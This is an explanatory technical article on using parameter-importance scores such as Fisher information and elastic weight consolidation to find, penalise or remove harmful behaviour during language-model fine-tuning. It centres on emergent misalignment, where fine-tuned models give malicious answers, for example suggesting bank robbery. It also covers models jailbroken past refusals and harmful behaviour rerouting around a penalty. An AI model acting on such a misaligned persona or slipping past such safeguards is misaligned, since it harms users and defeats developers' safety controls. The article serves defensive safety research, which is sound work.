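# Using parameter-importance estimates to find and penalise harmful behaviour during fine-tuning

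## The question and the ideas behind it

Parameter-importance estimates rate how much a given behaviour depends on each weight in a neural network. They come from continual learning, which studies how to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones. Weights that score high on an old task are kept close to their existing values while the network learns a new one. In AI safety, the same scores might identify the weights behind a harmful behaviour, so that fine-tuning could suppress them or stop them from changing. Whether that works depends on what the scores measure and how the network stores harmful behaviour.

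### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of stored matrices, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The entries of those matrices are the model's weights, or parameters, and large models have many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For language models, the loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3.0. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and all the others stayed the same. Each training step uses the gradient to change the weights slightly in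 a direction that lowers the loss.

Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a finished model, using a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It can be quick. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice in 397 steps (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026).

Their run used low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune with less memory and compute. The original matrix W stays frozen. Training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-32 adapter for it has about 262,000. Changing one entry of B shifts a whole row of W + sBA, so individual weights no longer change independently. Any rule about individual weights, including one based on importance scores, therefore has to be translated before it can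 be applied to adapter training.

### Forgetting, and protecting what mattered before

A network that learns task A and then trains only on task B tends to lose its ability to do A, often abruptly. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the loss for B doesn't measure performance on A, so the gradient steps overwrite weights that were important for A. Mixing old examples into the new training avoids it, but this requires storing and replaying those examples, and the stored set grows with every task.

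Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy that needs no replay. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty that pulls every weight back towards its value at the end of task A, called the anchor. Pulling equally hard on every weight would leave the network too little freedom to learn task B, so EWC multiplies each weight's squared movement by its Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's outputs are to that weight. This holds the weights that mattered to A more tightly than the rest. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected a good compromise to exist because a large network can usually do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so one of the good settings for B probably lies close to the setting already found for A.

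Fisher information is one of several measures of parameter importance. *SPARS* (2026), a paper on continual learning, defines importance in general as how much a small change in a parameter alters the model's output. A parameter's score depends on the examples used to compute it. Scores from arithmetic problems, for instance, show which parameters arithmetic depends on. Scores from examples of a behaviour that someone wants to suppress (the target data) should therefore show which parameters that behaviour depends on. A second set of scores can come from examples of the abilities to be kept (the preservation data).

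But mistakes do more damage in the reversed setting. If EWC protects a weight that task A never needed, the network becomes slightly less able to learn task B. Deleting a weight that looks harmful damages the network's grammar or arithmetic if they also depend on that weight.

### Circuits and lists of weights

People who hope to find harmful behaviour in a network's weights often talk about finding the behaviour's "circuit". The word has a fairly strict meaning in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input) that corresponds to something meaningful, such as a curve in an image. *Understanding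 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also allows larger components to be the nodes of a circuit.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI give a small example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then traced how one model closes a string with the right quotation mark. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One indicates a quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first number to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the string has to close. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits and found that the model could still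 do the task with every other node frozen at its average value, but did badly without the circuit's own nodes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) explains that the first of these tests is the usual one for whether a circuit is faithful.

A set of high-scoring weights is only a ranking with a cut-off. It doesn't show what each weight contributes or how the weights work together, and nobody has yet tested whether the behaviour survives without the rest of the network or fails without the set. The set is also likely to include weights that aren't specific to the harmful behaviour. A model that gives dangerous medical advice still has to write grammatical sentences, stay on the subject and use the right names for drugs, so the weights that do those jobs will score high on the target data too.

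Single weights also don't divide up neatly by behaviour. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, note that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. They looked for weights whose role fits a short description that still holds on new text. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, about 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed the strictest version of the test. Nearly all the models people fine-tune are dense, however, and in Pythia-70m, a small dense model, 0.4% passed.

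Even a successful intervention would not show that the list is a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the general point that changing a behaviour through an intervention falls far short of precisely identifying the mechanism behind it. The word "circuit" is still used loosely. Haseeb and Tahir ask about a circuit in their title, but they compare the five highest-ranked attention heads in each of three models. They then test those heads by replacing their outputs with the original model's.

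Changing the selected weights could still suppress harmful behaviour even if nobody understands the mechanism. But experiments have to show that the change reduces the harm and leaves other behaviour intact, because high importance scores alone are not enough evidence.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the recent work on harmful behaviour in fine-tuning concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues used this term in 2025, when they reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to the publisher's notice on Nature Asia, the effect arises in several leading models, and how it spreads between tasks remains unclear.

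In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user says they need money quickly and asks for ten ideas, the fine-tuned model starts its list with robbing a bank, followed by a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, whereas the ordinary GPT-4o starts with freelance work.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count a case as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused the increase in bad behaviour, if both the prompt and the bad content fall outside the training domain, and if the change is more than a loss of competence. This excludes a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice, because it has only learned its task. It also excludes a model that has become readier to comply with harmful requests, because weakened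 refusals are a related but separate failure. In most studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Under a common rule, an answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues warn that reported rates vary with the judge, the thresholds and the questions.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saw a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger than bad code, since Haseeb and Tahir got the effect from it in their three-billion-parameter model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of that effect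 disappeared when the responses were made similar in length. A fall in measured misalignment can therefore have a mundane cause such as response length, so any claim that a method suppresses the behaviour needs good controls.

The cause is also contested, and it affects how importance scores could be used. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model. Others focus on the intent implied by the training data, or on properties of the training process. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a link with catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites part of the earlier safety training. If forgetting is the main cause, EWC in its original form is a natural remedy, because it can score the weights that safe behaviour depends on and protect them. If a latent persona grows stronger, the reversed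 use makes more sense, because the aim is then to find the weights that carry the persona. Both explanations could be partly true.

### Removal and prevention

Two tasks go by similar names in this literature. Removal tries to take unwanted behaviour or knowledge out of the weights of a model that already has it, while prevention tries to stop fine-tuning from adding the behaviour to a model that behaves acceptably. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, argue for prevention from the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because correcting a model afterwards means that a broadly misaligned model has existed in the meantime. They say a good defence should block the broad misalignment while still letting the model learn its assigned task, including harmless tasks far from anything it did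 before, and write coherent answers.

A penalty that pulls weights back to their starting values pulls the model towards safety in prevention, because the starting model is safe. In removal, the starting model is already harmful, so the same penalty on the same weights would preserve the harmful behaviour.

A model that already misbehaves will supply examples of the behaviour for scoring, but a well-behaved one rarely will. One way around this is to misalign a copy of the model on purpose and study how it differs from the original, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) do in *BLOCK-EM*. Like the importance approach, their method finds what changed in the misaligned copy and then discourages that change in the real run, but it penalises the strengthening of internal features and leaves individual weights free.

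The distinction between preventing bad behaviour and removing it is less clear in emergent misalignment. If the persona account is right, the capacity for the bad behaviour was in the weights before fine-tuning, and prevention means keeping it inactive. A model defended this way could pass every test and still contain the capacity that a removal method would have tried to eliminate.

### Four things to do with a score

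Suppose a weight stands at 0.8, has a high score, and would end up at 0.5 if the new task had its way.

The first option is to protect the weight by freezing it at 0.8. The second is to update only this weight and the other high scorers, so that it can move to 0.5 while the rest of the network stays fixed. The third is to shrink it, say to 0.4, or delete it by setting it to zero, which is known as pruning. The last is to penalise its movement, as EWC does. A penalty twice as strong as the new task's pull would leave the weight at 0.7, and one a fifth as strong as that pull would let it move to 0.55. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) cites uses of Fisher scores in ordinary machine learning to protect weights, guide pruning and choose which weights to fine-tune.

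How to use an importance score depends on the data it was computed from. When the score comes from target data, deleting the high-scoring weights or restricting unlearning to them is an attempt to remove the behaviour. Freezing those weights at a safe model's values, or penalising changes from those values, suits prevention. Freezing or penalising weights that score high on preservation data protects wanted abilities, as in ordinary continual learning. A method can also combine both kinds of score, for instance by deleting only weights that rank high on the target data and low on the preservation data.

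### Reliability, collateral damage and rerouting

The value of these methods depends on three questions. The first is whether the scores reliably select the weights responsible for the behaviour. The scores are estimated from a limited set of examples, and they describe the effect of small changes to the weights, whereas deleting a weight is often a large change. A fair test compares the selected weights with a random set of the same size.

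Collateral damage is the loss of wanted abilities as a side effect of penalising harmful behaviour. Some loss is likely because individual weights serve several purposes. The method has failed if the model stops giving harmful answers because it can no longer give good ones.

Rerouting is the possibility that training produces the penalised behaviour through weights or features that the penalty doesn't cover. Kirkpatrick and colleagues relied on a large network being able to do a task with many different settings of its weights. If that holds, the network can probably also produce a harmful behaviour with many different settings, and fine-tuning that still rewards the behaviour could find any of them that the penalty doesn't discourage.

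## How importance scores are computed and reversed

Importance scores measure different things, and the differences matter more for suppressing a behaviour than for protecting one. Most scores in use are versions of the Fisher information in EWC or attempts to fix its faults.

### From Bayes' rule to the EWC penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A and now has to learn task B. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights, written θ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues started instead from the probability of every possible setting, given the data for both tasks. This is the posterior, and Bayes' rule splits its logarithm into three terms:

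log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A)

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B, which is computable during training. The last term doesn't depend on θ, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, noticed that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had written this term incorrectly, but the mistake is harmless because the term doesn't depend on θ. The middle term, the posterior after task A, contains everything the network has to remember about task A.

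Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it around *a*, the weights at the end of task A. Training has just reached a minimum there, which means that the slope of −log p(θ | A) is zero. The leading term that remains is quadratic:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − a)ᵀ H (θ − a) + constant

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. A distribution with a quadratic log-probability is Gaussian, so this step, called the Laplace approximation, replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian centred on *a*. The Gaussian is narrow for weights that would raise the loss quickly if changed and wide for the rest.

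Computing H for a large network is impractical. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix F instead, because it needs only first derivatives, never gives a negative penalty, and matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum. Huszár supplies the scaling: H is roughly N times F, where N is the number of examples in task A, plus a contribution from any prior belief about the weights, which EWC leaves out. F still has an entry for every pair of weights, or a billion billion entries for a billion weights, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number Fᵢ per weight. An adjustable constant λ takes the place of N. Training on task B then minimises

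L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

where L_B is the ordinary loss on task B.

The derivation assumes that the network is at a minimum for task A, that θ stays close to *a*, and that the effects of different weights don't interact. Suppression is especially likely to violate the first two assumptions, because a safe model isn't at a minimum of the loss on harmful answers and setting a weight to zero can move θ far from *a*.

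### Versions of the Fisher information

The true Fisher information of weight i, written Fᵢ, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to that weight. The average covers many inputs and, for each input, outputs sampled according to the model's own probabilities. If the weight changes by a small amount δ, the model's output distribution shifts by about ½Fᵢδ², measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

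The empirical Fisher uses the label in the data instead of an output from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, stress that, despite its name, it is not an estimate of the true Fisher. The two agree at a minimum of the loss only if the model can reproduce the process that generated the data and there are enough examples for the model's size. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which brings every example's gradient close to zero. The empirical Fisher then also approaches zero, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian, which generally stays above zero.

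The exact calculation is demanding because it needs a separate gradient for every possible output, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position. Drawing one output from the model gives an unbiased estimate, and Kunstner and colleagues point out that this takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes a cruder version, used by popular software libraries, that averages the gradients of a whole batch and squares the average. Two examples with gradients of +1 and −1 should give a score of 1, but the batched version gives 0 because the gradients cancel. These choices affect both EWC's accuracy and the best value of λ, so describing the method only as "Fisher information" leaves out an important detail.

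The empirical Fisher can be justified as a way to keep each old example's loss unchanged. When the weights move slightly, an example's loss changes by approximately its gradient times the movement. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that penalising the average square of that change gives exactly the empirical-Fisher penalty. Because the change is squared, an example contributes only order ε² to the penalty when the model assigns probability 1 − ε to the correct class, so the examples that the model handles best get almost no protection.

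The choice between the true and empirical Fisher affects which behaviour the importance scores measure. Target data usually pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. The true Fisher uses the model's own answers instead, so if the model refuses, it scores weights by their importance to refusing. The empirical Fisher uses the harmful answers, so it scores weights by their importance to the behaviour to be suppressed. However, its scores shrink towards zero if the model already gives those answers confidently.

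### Scores from training, outputs and deletion

Fisher scores describe the network at one point, after training. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, scored weights along the way. At each training step, the gradient of a weight times its change gives that weight's share of the change in loss. Adding up these products and reversing the sign gives ωᵢ, the part of the total fall in loss that came from weight i. The synaptic intelligence score is

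Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

where Δᵢ is the net distance that the weight moved and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the squared distance makes the score behave like a second derivative. If the loss is a separate quadratic in each weight, Ωᵢ is proportional to the curvature, and a penalty built from it resembles EWC's.

A weight has a negative ωᵢ if its movements raised the loss overall. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) sets negative scores to zero so that they can't cancel the protection left by earlier tasks.

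Synaptic intelligence requires a record of the training run, which people outside the developer are unlikely to have for a downloaded model. Whoever trains a deliberately misaligned copy can record that training themselves. But Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that a network may use some of its pretrained weights without changing them much, and that synaptic intelligence underrates those weights. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens a persona the model had already learned in pretraining, synaptic intelligence could underrate many of the relevant weights.

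Aljundi and colleagues proposed memory aware synapses, a score that needs neither labels nor a training record. It measures how much the network's output changes when a weight changes slightly, by averaging the size of the output's gradient with respect to that weight over a set of inputs. Since a network has many outputs, the practical version first reduces them to the sum of their squares. The gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident and correct, because it doesn't depend on the loss.

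However, some large scores may have little to do with behaviour. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a class with a large negative logit, the raw number from which the network computes a probability. The class has almost no chance of being chosen, and a small change in its logit barely affects the probabilities. But because the logit is large in magnitude, the same small change has a large effect on the sum of squares, so the weights that produce the logit get high scores.

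The weight-times-gradient score estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were deleted. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) gives every connection a switch that is 1 when the connection is on and 0 when it is off. Testing each switch separately would take a pass through the data for every weight. *SNIP* instead lets the switches vary continuously between 0 and 1 and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each switch at 1. This derivative equals the weight times its gradient, wᵢgᵢ, and one forward and backward pass gives it for the whole network. Turning a connection off lowers its switch from 1 to 0, so it should change the loss by about −wᵢgᵢ.

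Lee and colleagues used only the magnitude of each score, scaled so that the magnitudes add up to 1. They were pruning networks before training and wanted to keep any connection with a large effect on the loss, whether the connection raised or lowered it. The sign of the score is harder to discard when the goal is to suppress a behaviour.

### A worked example

A single logistic unit has so few weights that every importance score can be checked by hand. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a logit z, and turns z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that the label is 1. If the weights are 1.2 and 0.54, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the label is 1, then z = 2.94, p is about 0.95, and the loss, −log p, is about 0.05.

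For this unit, the true Fisher of each weight is p(1 − p) times its squared input, and the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)² times the same squared input. The synaptic intelligence scores below also depend on the training history, so we assume both weights began at zero and moved in a straight line to their present values.

| Quantity | First weight (1.2) | Second weight (0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | 0.19 | 0.048 |
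| Empirical Fisher | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Memory aware synapses (size of the logit's gradient) | 2 | 1 |
| Weight times gradient | −0.12 | −0.027 |
| Actual rise in loss when the weight becomes zero | 0.41 | 0.035 |

For both weights, the true Fisher is 19 times the empirical one, because the ratio between them is p/(1 − p). About 95% of the true Fisher comes from label 0, which the data doesn't contain. The unit gives this label a probability of only 5%, but the squared gradient for it is large enough to outweigh that.

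Both repairs to EWC increase the empirical scores. Wiest's method divides each example's contribution by the squared gradient of its loss with respect to the output, which gives scores of 4 and 1. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every logit while computing the scores, so that the network appears confidently wrong, which gives about 3.6 and 0.90. In both cases the first weight still scores four times as high as the second. The repairs change how much this example would count relative to others that the unit fits less well.

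Synaptic intelligence gives the second weight a slightly higher score. The first weight accounted for 0.52 of the fall in loss and the second for 0.12, but the first moved more than twice as far, and dividing by the squared distance reverses the order. The score reflects how sensitive the loss was per unit of movement, not how much damage deleting the weight would do.

Weight times gradient estimates the effect of deleting a weight. It ranks the weights correctly, but it predicts that deleting the first one raises the loss by 0.12, when the actual rise is 0.41. The estimate is low because it uses the slope of the loss at the starting point, where the unit is confident and the slope is shallow. The slope steepens as the weight shrinks and the confidence falls. Adding the second-order term, ½wᵢ² times the second derivative, raises the prediction to 0.26, which is still too low.

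The diagonal approximation causes a separate error. If the first weight rises by 1 and the second falls by 2, z stays exactly the same and so does the unit's behaviour. The full Fisher matrix gives this movement no penalty. The diagonal version adds 0.19 for the first weight and 0.19 for the second (0.048 times 2²), as if the changes did separate damage. If both weights rise by 1, the error goes the other way: the diagonal gives 0.24, where the full matrix gives 0.43. (These figures leave out the common factor λ/2.)

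### Sign

If label 1 stands for a harmful answer, both weights in the example make that answer more likely, because both raise z. If the weights were 1.74 and −0.54 instead, z would still be 2.94, but the second weight would make the harmful answer less likely. Setting that weight to zero would raise the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.97.

The Fisher scores don't change, because they depend on the inputs and on p, and squaring the gradient removes its sign. The second weight's score is 0.048 whether the weight promotes the harm or suppresses it, so deleting weights with high Fisher scores on target data may remove safeguards along with the harm. Memory aware synapses has the same limitation, because it too uses only the size of a gradient.

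The sign of weight times gradient distinguishes weights that promote a behaviour from weights that suppress it, but taking the absolute value discards that sign. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) computes the signed score on harmful requests paired with harmful answers from a version of the model jailbroken to bypass its refusals. The loss is minus the log-probability of the harmful answer. A negative score means that deleting the weight would make the answer less likely, so the weight promotes the harm and becomes a candidate for deletion. Orgad and colleagues exclude weights with positive scores. In the modified logistic unit, the second weight's score changes from −0.027 to +0.027, so their rule would not delete it.

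Signed scores can cancel when they are averaged over many examples. If a weight promotes one harmful answer and suppresses another, its average score can be nearly zero even though it affects both. Fisher scores avoid this because they square each example's gradient before averaging. Signed scores are also all zero if the model is at an exact minimum of its average loss on the target data, because the average gradient there is zero. The method therefore needs a model that produces the behaviour but hasn't been fitted perfectly to the examples used for scoring.

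### Contrast with wanted abilities

Signed scores still pick out weights for general skills such as grammar, because those weights also lower the loss on harmful answers. The target scores therefore need to be compared with scores from preservation data.

Let Tᵢ be a weight's score on target data and Pᵢ its score on preservation data. One way to compare them is the ratio Tᵢ/(Pᵢ + ε), where a small ε prevents division by zero. Selective synaptic dampening, a machine-unlearning method, compares scores this way. The ratio can overrate weights that matter little to either dataset. For example, a weight with Tᵢ = 0.001 and Pᵢ = 0.00001 has a ratio of about 100, while one with Tᵢ = 5 and Pᵢ = 1 has a ratio of only about 5. Setting a minimum value for Tᵢ would exclude the first weight.

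Orgad and colleagues use a set difference to choose which weights to delete. They take the top fraction q of weights by importance on the target data and exclude any that are also in the top fraction p on the preservation data. The preservation scores ignore sign, because a large effect on ordinary abilities in either direction is a reason to keep a weight. Both fractions are settings to tune on held-out examples. The method depends only on rankings, so tiny denominators don't distort it, but it spares any weight that is in both top fractions, even the one most important for the harm.

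Rankings have another advantage when the scores come from an empirical Fisher. In the original logistic unit, the first weight scores 0.010 if the example carries label 1 and 3.6 if it carries label 0, about 360 times as much, because the unit assigns label 0 a low probability. A well-behaved language model assigns harmful answers a low probability and ordinary answers a high one, so its target scores may be much larger across the board, regardless of what each weight does. A common factor like this pushes many weights over a fixed ratio threshold but doesn't change their order.

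Neither calculation can make up for a poor choice of preservation data. If the target data is bad medical advice and the preservation data is general conversation, weights that store drug names will look specific to the harm. Good medical advice on the same questions would be a much closer comparison. Orgad and colleagues use general instructions, after filtering out prompts about safety.

### The anchor

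Suppose the logistic unit's first weight is 1.2 in a harmful model and 0.2 in a clean one, with an importance score of 0.19. If the penalty is anchored at 1.2, it is zero at the harmful value and 0.095λ at the clean one. Anchoring it at 0.2 swaps these two amounts. The anchor therefore determines which value is penalised, and the importance score, which is the same in both cases, sets only how strongly.

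Anchoring the weights to the model that contains the unwanted behaviour can still make sense if another term in the objective causes the forgetting. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) uses an EWC penalty around the initial weights to limit the loss of other knowledge during unlearning. The method has no preservation data, so it computes the Fisher scores from the examples to be forgotten. The penalty may therefore also protect the weights that unlearning has to change.

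Importance scores also depend on the weights of the model used to compute them. With the first weight at 0.2, the logistic unit is less confident, and the true Fisher of that weight rises from 0.19 to 0.81. In ordinary EWC, the scores and the anchor come from the same model, and the penalty approximates the loss on that model's old task. A penalty that combines scores from a misaligned copy with an anchor at the clean model doesn't approximate the loss on any task. It may still work, but it's a heuristic that the Bayesian derivation doesn't support.

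When training has several stages, developers must choose which weights to anchor the penalty to. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested adding a new penalty after each task, centred on the weights at that point. Huszár showed that the Bayesian derivation leads to a single penalty, centred on the most recent weights, with the Fisher scores of all earlier tasks added together. Keeping the earlier penalty as well counts the first task twice, because the most recent weights were trained under that penalty. In safety work, following Huszár's rule would be a mistake if an intermediate stage had introduced harmful behaviour, because the new anchor would include that behaviour.

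### The reversed objectives

The value of weight i is hᵢ in the harmful model and cᵢ in a clean one. L_task is the loss on the task the model is supposed to learn, or on preservation data if the only aim is to remove the harmful behaviour. There are several ways to use importance scores in training.

The simplest, deleting or shrinking the selected weights directly, doesn't involve training. A gradual version adds a penalty that shrinks weights in proportion to their target scores:

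L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Tᵢ θᵢ²

This penalty is EWC with the anchor at zero. It doesn't need a clean model, but zero has no special connection with good behaviour. Fisher scores are unsigned, so if Tᵢ is a Fisher score, the penalty also shrinks the weights that suppress the harmful behaviour. In that case, a signed score should first be used to select which weights to penalise.

If a clean model exists, it is a better anchor:

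L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Tᵢ (θᵢ − cᵢ)²

Penalising the distance between the selected weights and their clean values can be used to prevent harmful behaviour when training starts from the clean weights, or to remove it when training starts from the harmful ones. If a model became harmful during fine-tuning, the developer can use the earlier checkpoint as the clean version, but there may be no clean version if the model learned the behaviour in pretraining. The penalty also resists every change to the selected weights, including changes that would make the model safer or that a harmless task needs.

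Bayes' rule suggests another reversal. *Variational Bayesian Unlearning* (2020) starts from the fact that the posterior without some of the training data equals the full posterior divided by the likelihood of the erased data, up to a constant. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. Putting EWC's Gaussian in place of the full posterior gives an objective to minimise:

−L_T(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − hᵢ)²

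L_T is the loss on the target data, and Fᵢ is computed from all the data the model learned from. The target loss has a minus sign, so training makes the harmful answers less likely, while the positive penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) develops this approach for image generators. It uses a surrogate for the likelihood term and replaces the original data with samples from the model. The justification is weaker for a behaviour such as emergent misalignment, which doesn't correspond to a known subset of the training examples.

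Errors in the Gaussian carry over into the result. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) argues that a more accurate posterior should improve unlearning for objectives of the same form, which combine a forgetting term with a term that keeps the result close to the full posterior.

Raising the target loss has its own danger, because −log p has no upper limit as p approaches zero. The quadratic penalty is enough to stop this growth in a logistic unit, whose loss grows only in proportion to its weights, but in a deep network several weights growing together can make the loss grow faster than the penalty. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) therefore takes smaller steps when raising the loss on the data to be forgotten than when lowering it on the data to be kept. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) found that unlearning worked best when the model's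 outputs on the data to be forgotten had moved a moderate distance from the original model's, so maximising that distance is probably the wrong aim.

The most literal way to reverse EWC is to change the sign of its penalty:

L_task(θ) − (λ/2) Σᵢ Tᵢ (θᵢ − hᵢ)²

The penalty now rewards moving important weights away from their harmful values, and the reward grows with distance. In the logistic unit from earlier, with weights 1.2 and 0.54 and λ set to 1, moving the first weight by 100 makes the negative penalty about −954. If the weight moves down, the ordinary loss on label 1 rises to about 197 and the total is −757. If it moves up, the ordinary loss is almost zero and the total is −954. Moving it by 1,000 in either direction would give a far lower total. The penalty falls with the square of the distance, while the loss rises at most in proportion to the distance, so the objective is unbounded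 below for any positive λ.

The negative penalty also rewards moving the weight up exactly as much as moving it down, even though moving it up makes the unit more certain of the harmful answer. The penalty has zero slope at the harmful weights, so the first small movements, which come from L_task or noise, determine which way the weight goes. Limiting the total distance would keep the objective finite but wouldn't set the direction.

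In the Bayesian subtraction, replacing L_T with its own Fisher quadratic would cancel the target data's share of the penalty and leave a positive penalty from the remaining data. The minimum of that penalty would still be at the harmful weights, so the weights would not change. The quadratic omits the slope of the target loss, which indicates the direction to move the weights.

Comparing two models can supply the direction that importance scores lack. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) trains a copy of a dialogue model on answers containing made-up content, the behaviour it aims to remove. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's, known as a task vector, gives a direction and a finite distance for every weight. The method uses Fisher scores to scale each entry of this vector, then subtracts it from the original model's weights,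 so the weights that matter most to the unwanted behaviour move the most.

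## What theory predicts when training continues under a penalty

If fine-tuning still rewards a penalised behaviour, the model may learn to produce it through other weights whose changes are penalised less. A short calculation shows how small the penalty for those changes can be.

### Spreading: an illustration

The derivation below is an illustration, far simpler than a real network. Suppose that a behaviour, such as the log-odds of a harmful answer, depends linearly on n weights. If weight i moves by dᵢ, the behaviour changes by

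c = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

where aᵢ is the behaviour's sensitivity to weight i. Let each weight's Fisher information be Fᵢ = aᵢ². An EWC penalty anchored at the starting weights, with λ set to 1, is then ½ Σᵢ aᵢ²dᵢ². Weight i supplies the part sᵢ = aᵢdᵢ of the change, so the penalty equals ½ Σᵢ sᵢ², and the parts add up to c.

When n numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal. The diagonal penalty is therefore smallest when each weight contributes c/n to the total c, which gives a penalty of c²/(2n). The full Fisher matrix has entries aᵢaⱼ, so its penalty is ½(Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ)², or c²/2, whichever weights move. With 1,000 weights, the smallest diagonal penalty is a thousandth of the full-matrix penalty.

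Take three weights with sensitivities 3, 1 and 1, and a change of c = 1:

| Route | Movements | First weight's share | Diagonal penalty | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.27, 0.09, 0.09 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Cheapest under the diagonal penalty | 0.11, 0.33, 0.33 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| First weight frozen | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its sensitivity, so each weight's contribution to the change in behaviour is proportional to its squared sensitivity, and the first weight accounts for 9/11 of the change. The diagonal penalty reduces that share to a third. The behaviour changes just as much, and the weights move further in total (0.48 instead of 0.30).

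The change spreads across the weights gradually. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the EWC penalty to a spring, which exerts no force at rest, so the first steps are the same as without the penalty. If the task pushes on the behaviour with a constant strength k, weight i has contributed (k/λ)(1 − e^(−λaᵢ²t)) of the change by time t. The first weight's share starts at 82%, falls to 76% when λt is 0.1 and to 44% when λt is 1, and then approaches 33%. The total change in behaviour approaches nk/λ under the diagonal penalty, compared with k/λ under the full matrix. Multiplying λ by n would reduce the diagonal penalty's total to k/λ, but it would also make that penalty n times as strong against movements whose effects cancel out, which the full matrix does not penalise.

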